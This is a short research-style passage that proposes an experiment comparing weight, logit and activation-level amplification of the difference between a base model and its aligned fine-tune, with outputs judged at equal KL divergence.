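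Existing methods are enough to run the missing experiment. A researcher could take one starting model and the aligned model trained from it, and amplify the difference between them in the weights and in the logits. For the activations, they could add multiples of the average of h₁ − h₀ at one layer of the starting model. Judges would compare answers from the three methods at equal KL divergence. If quality peaked at the same KL divergence each time, a developer could find that value at whichever level was easiest to test and use it for the other two. If the peaks differed, the developer would have to search at each level separately.
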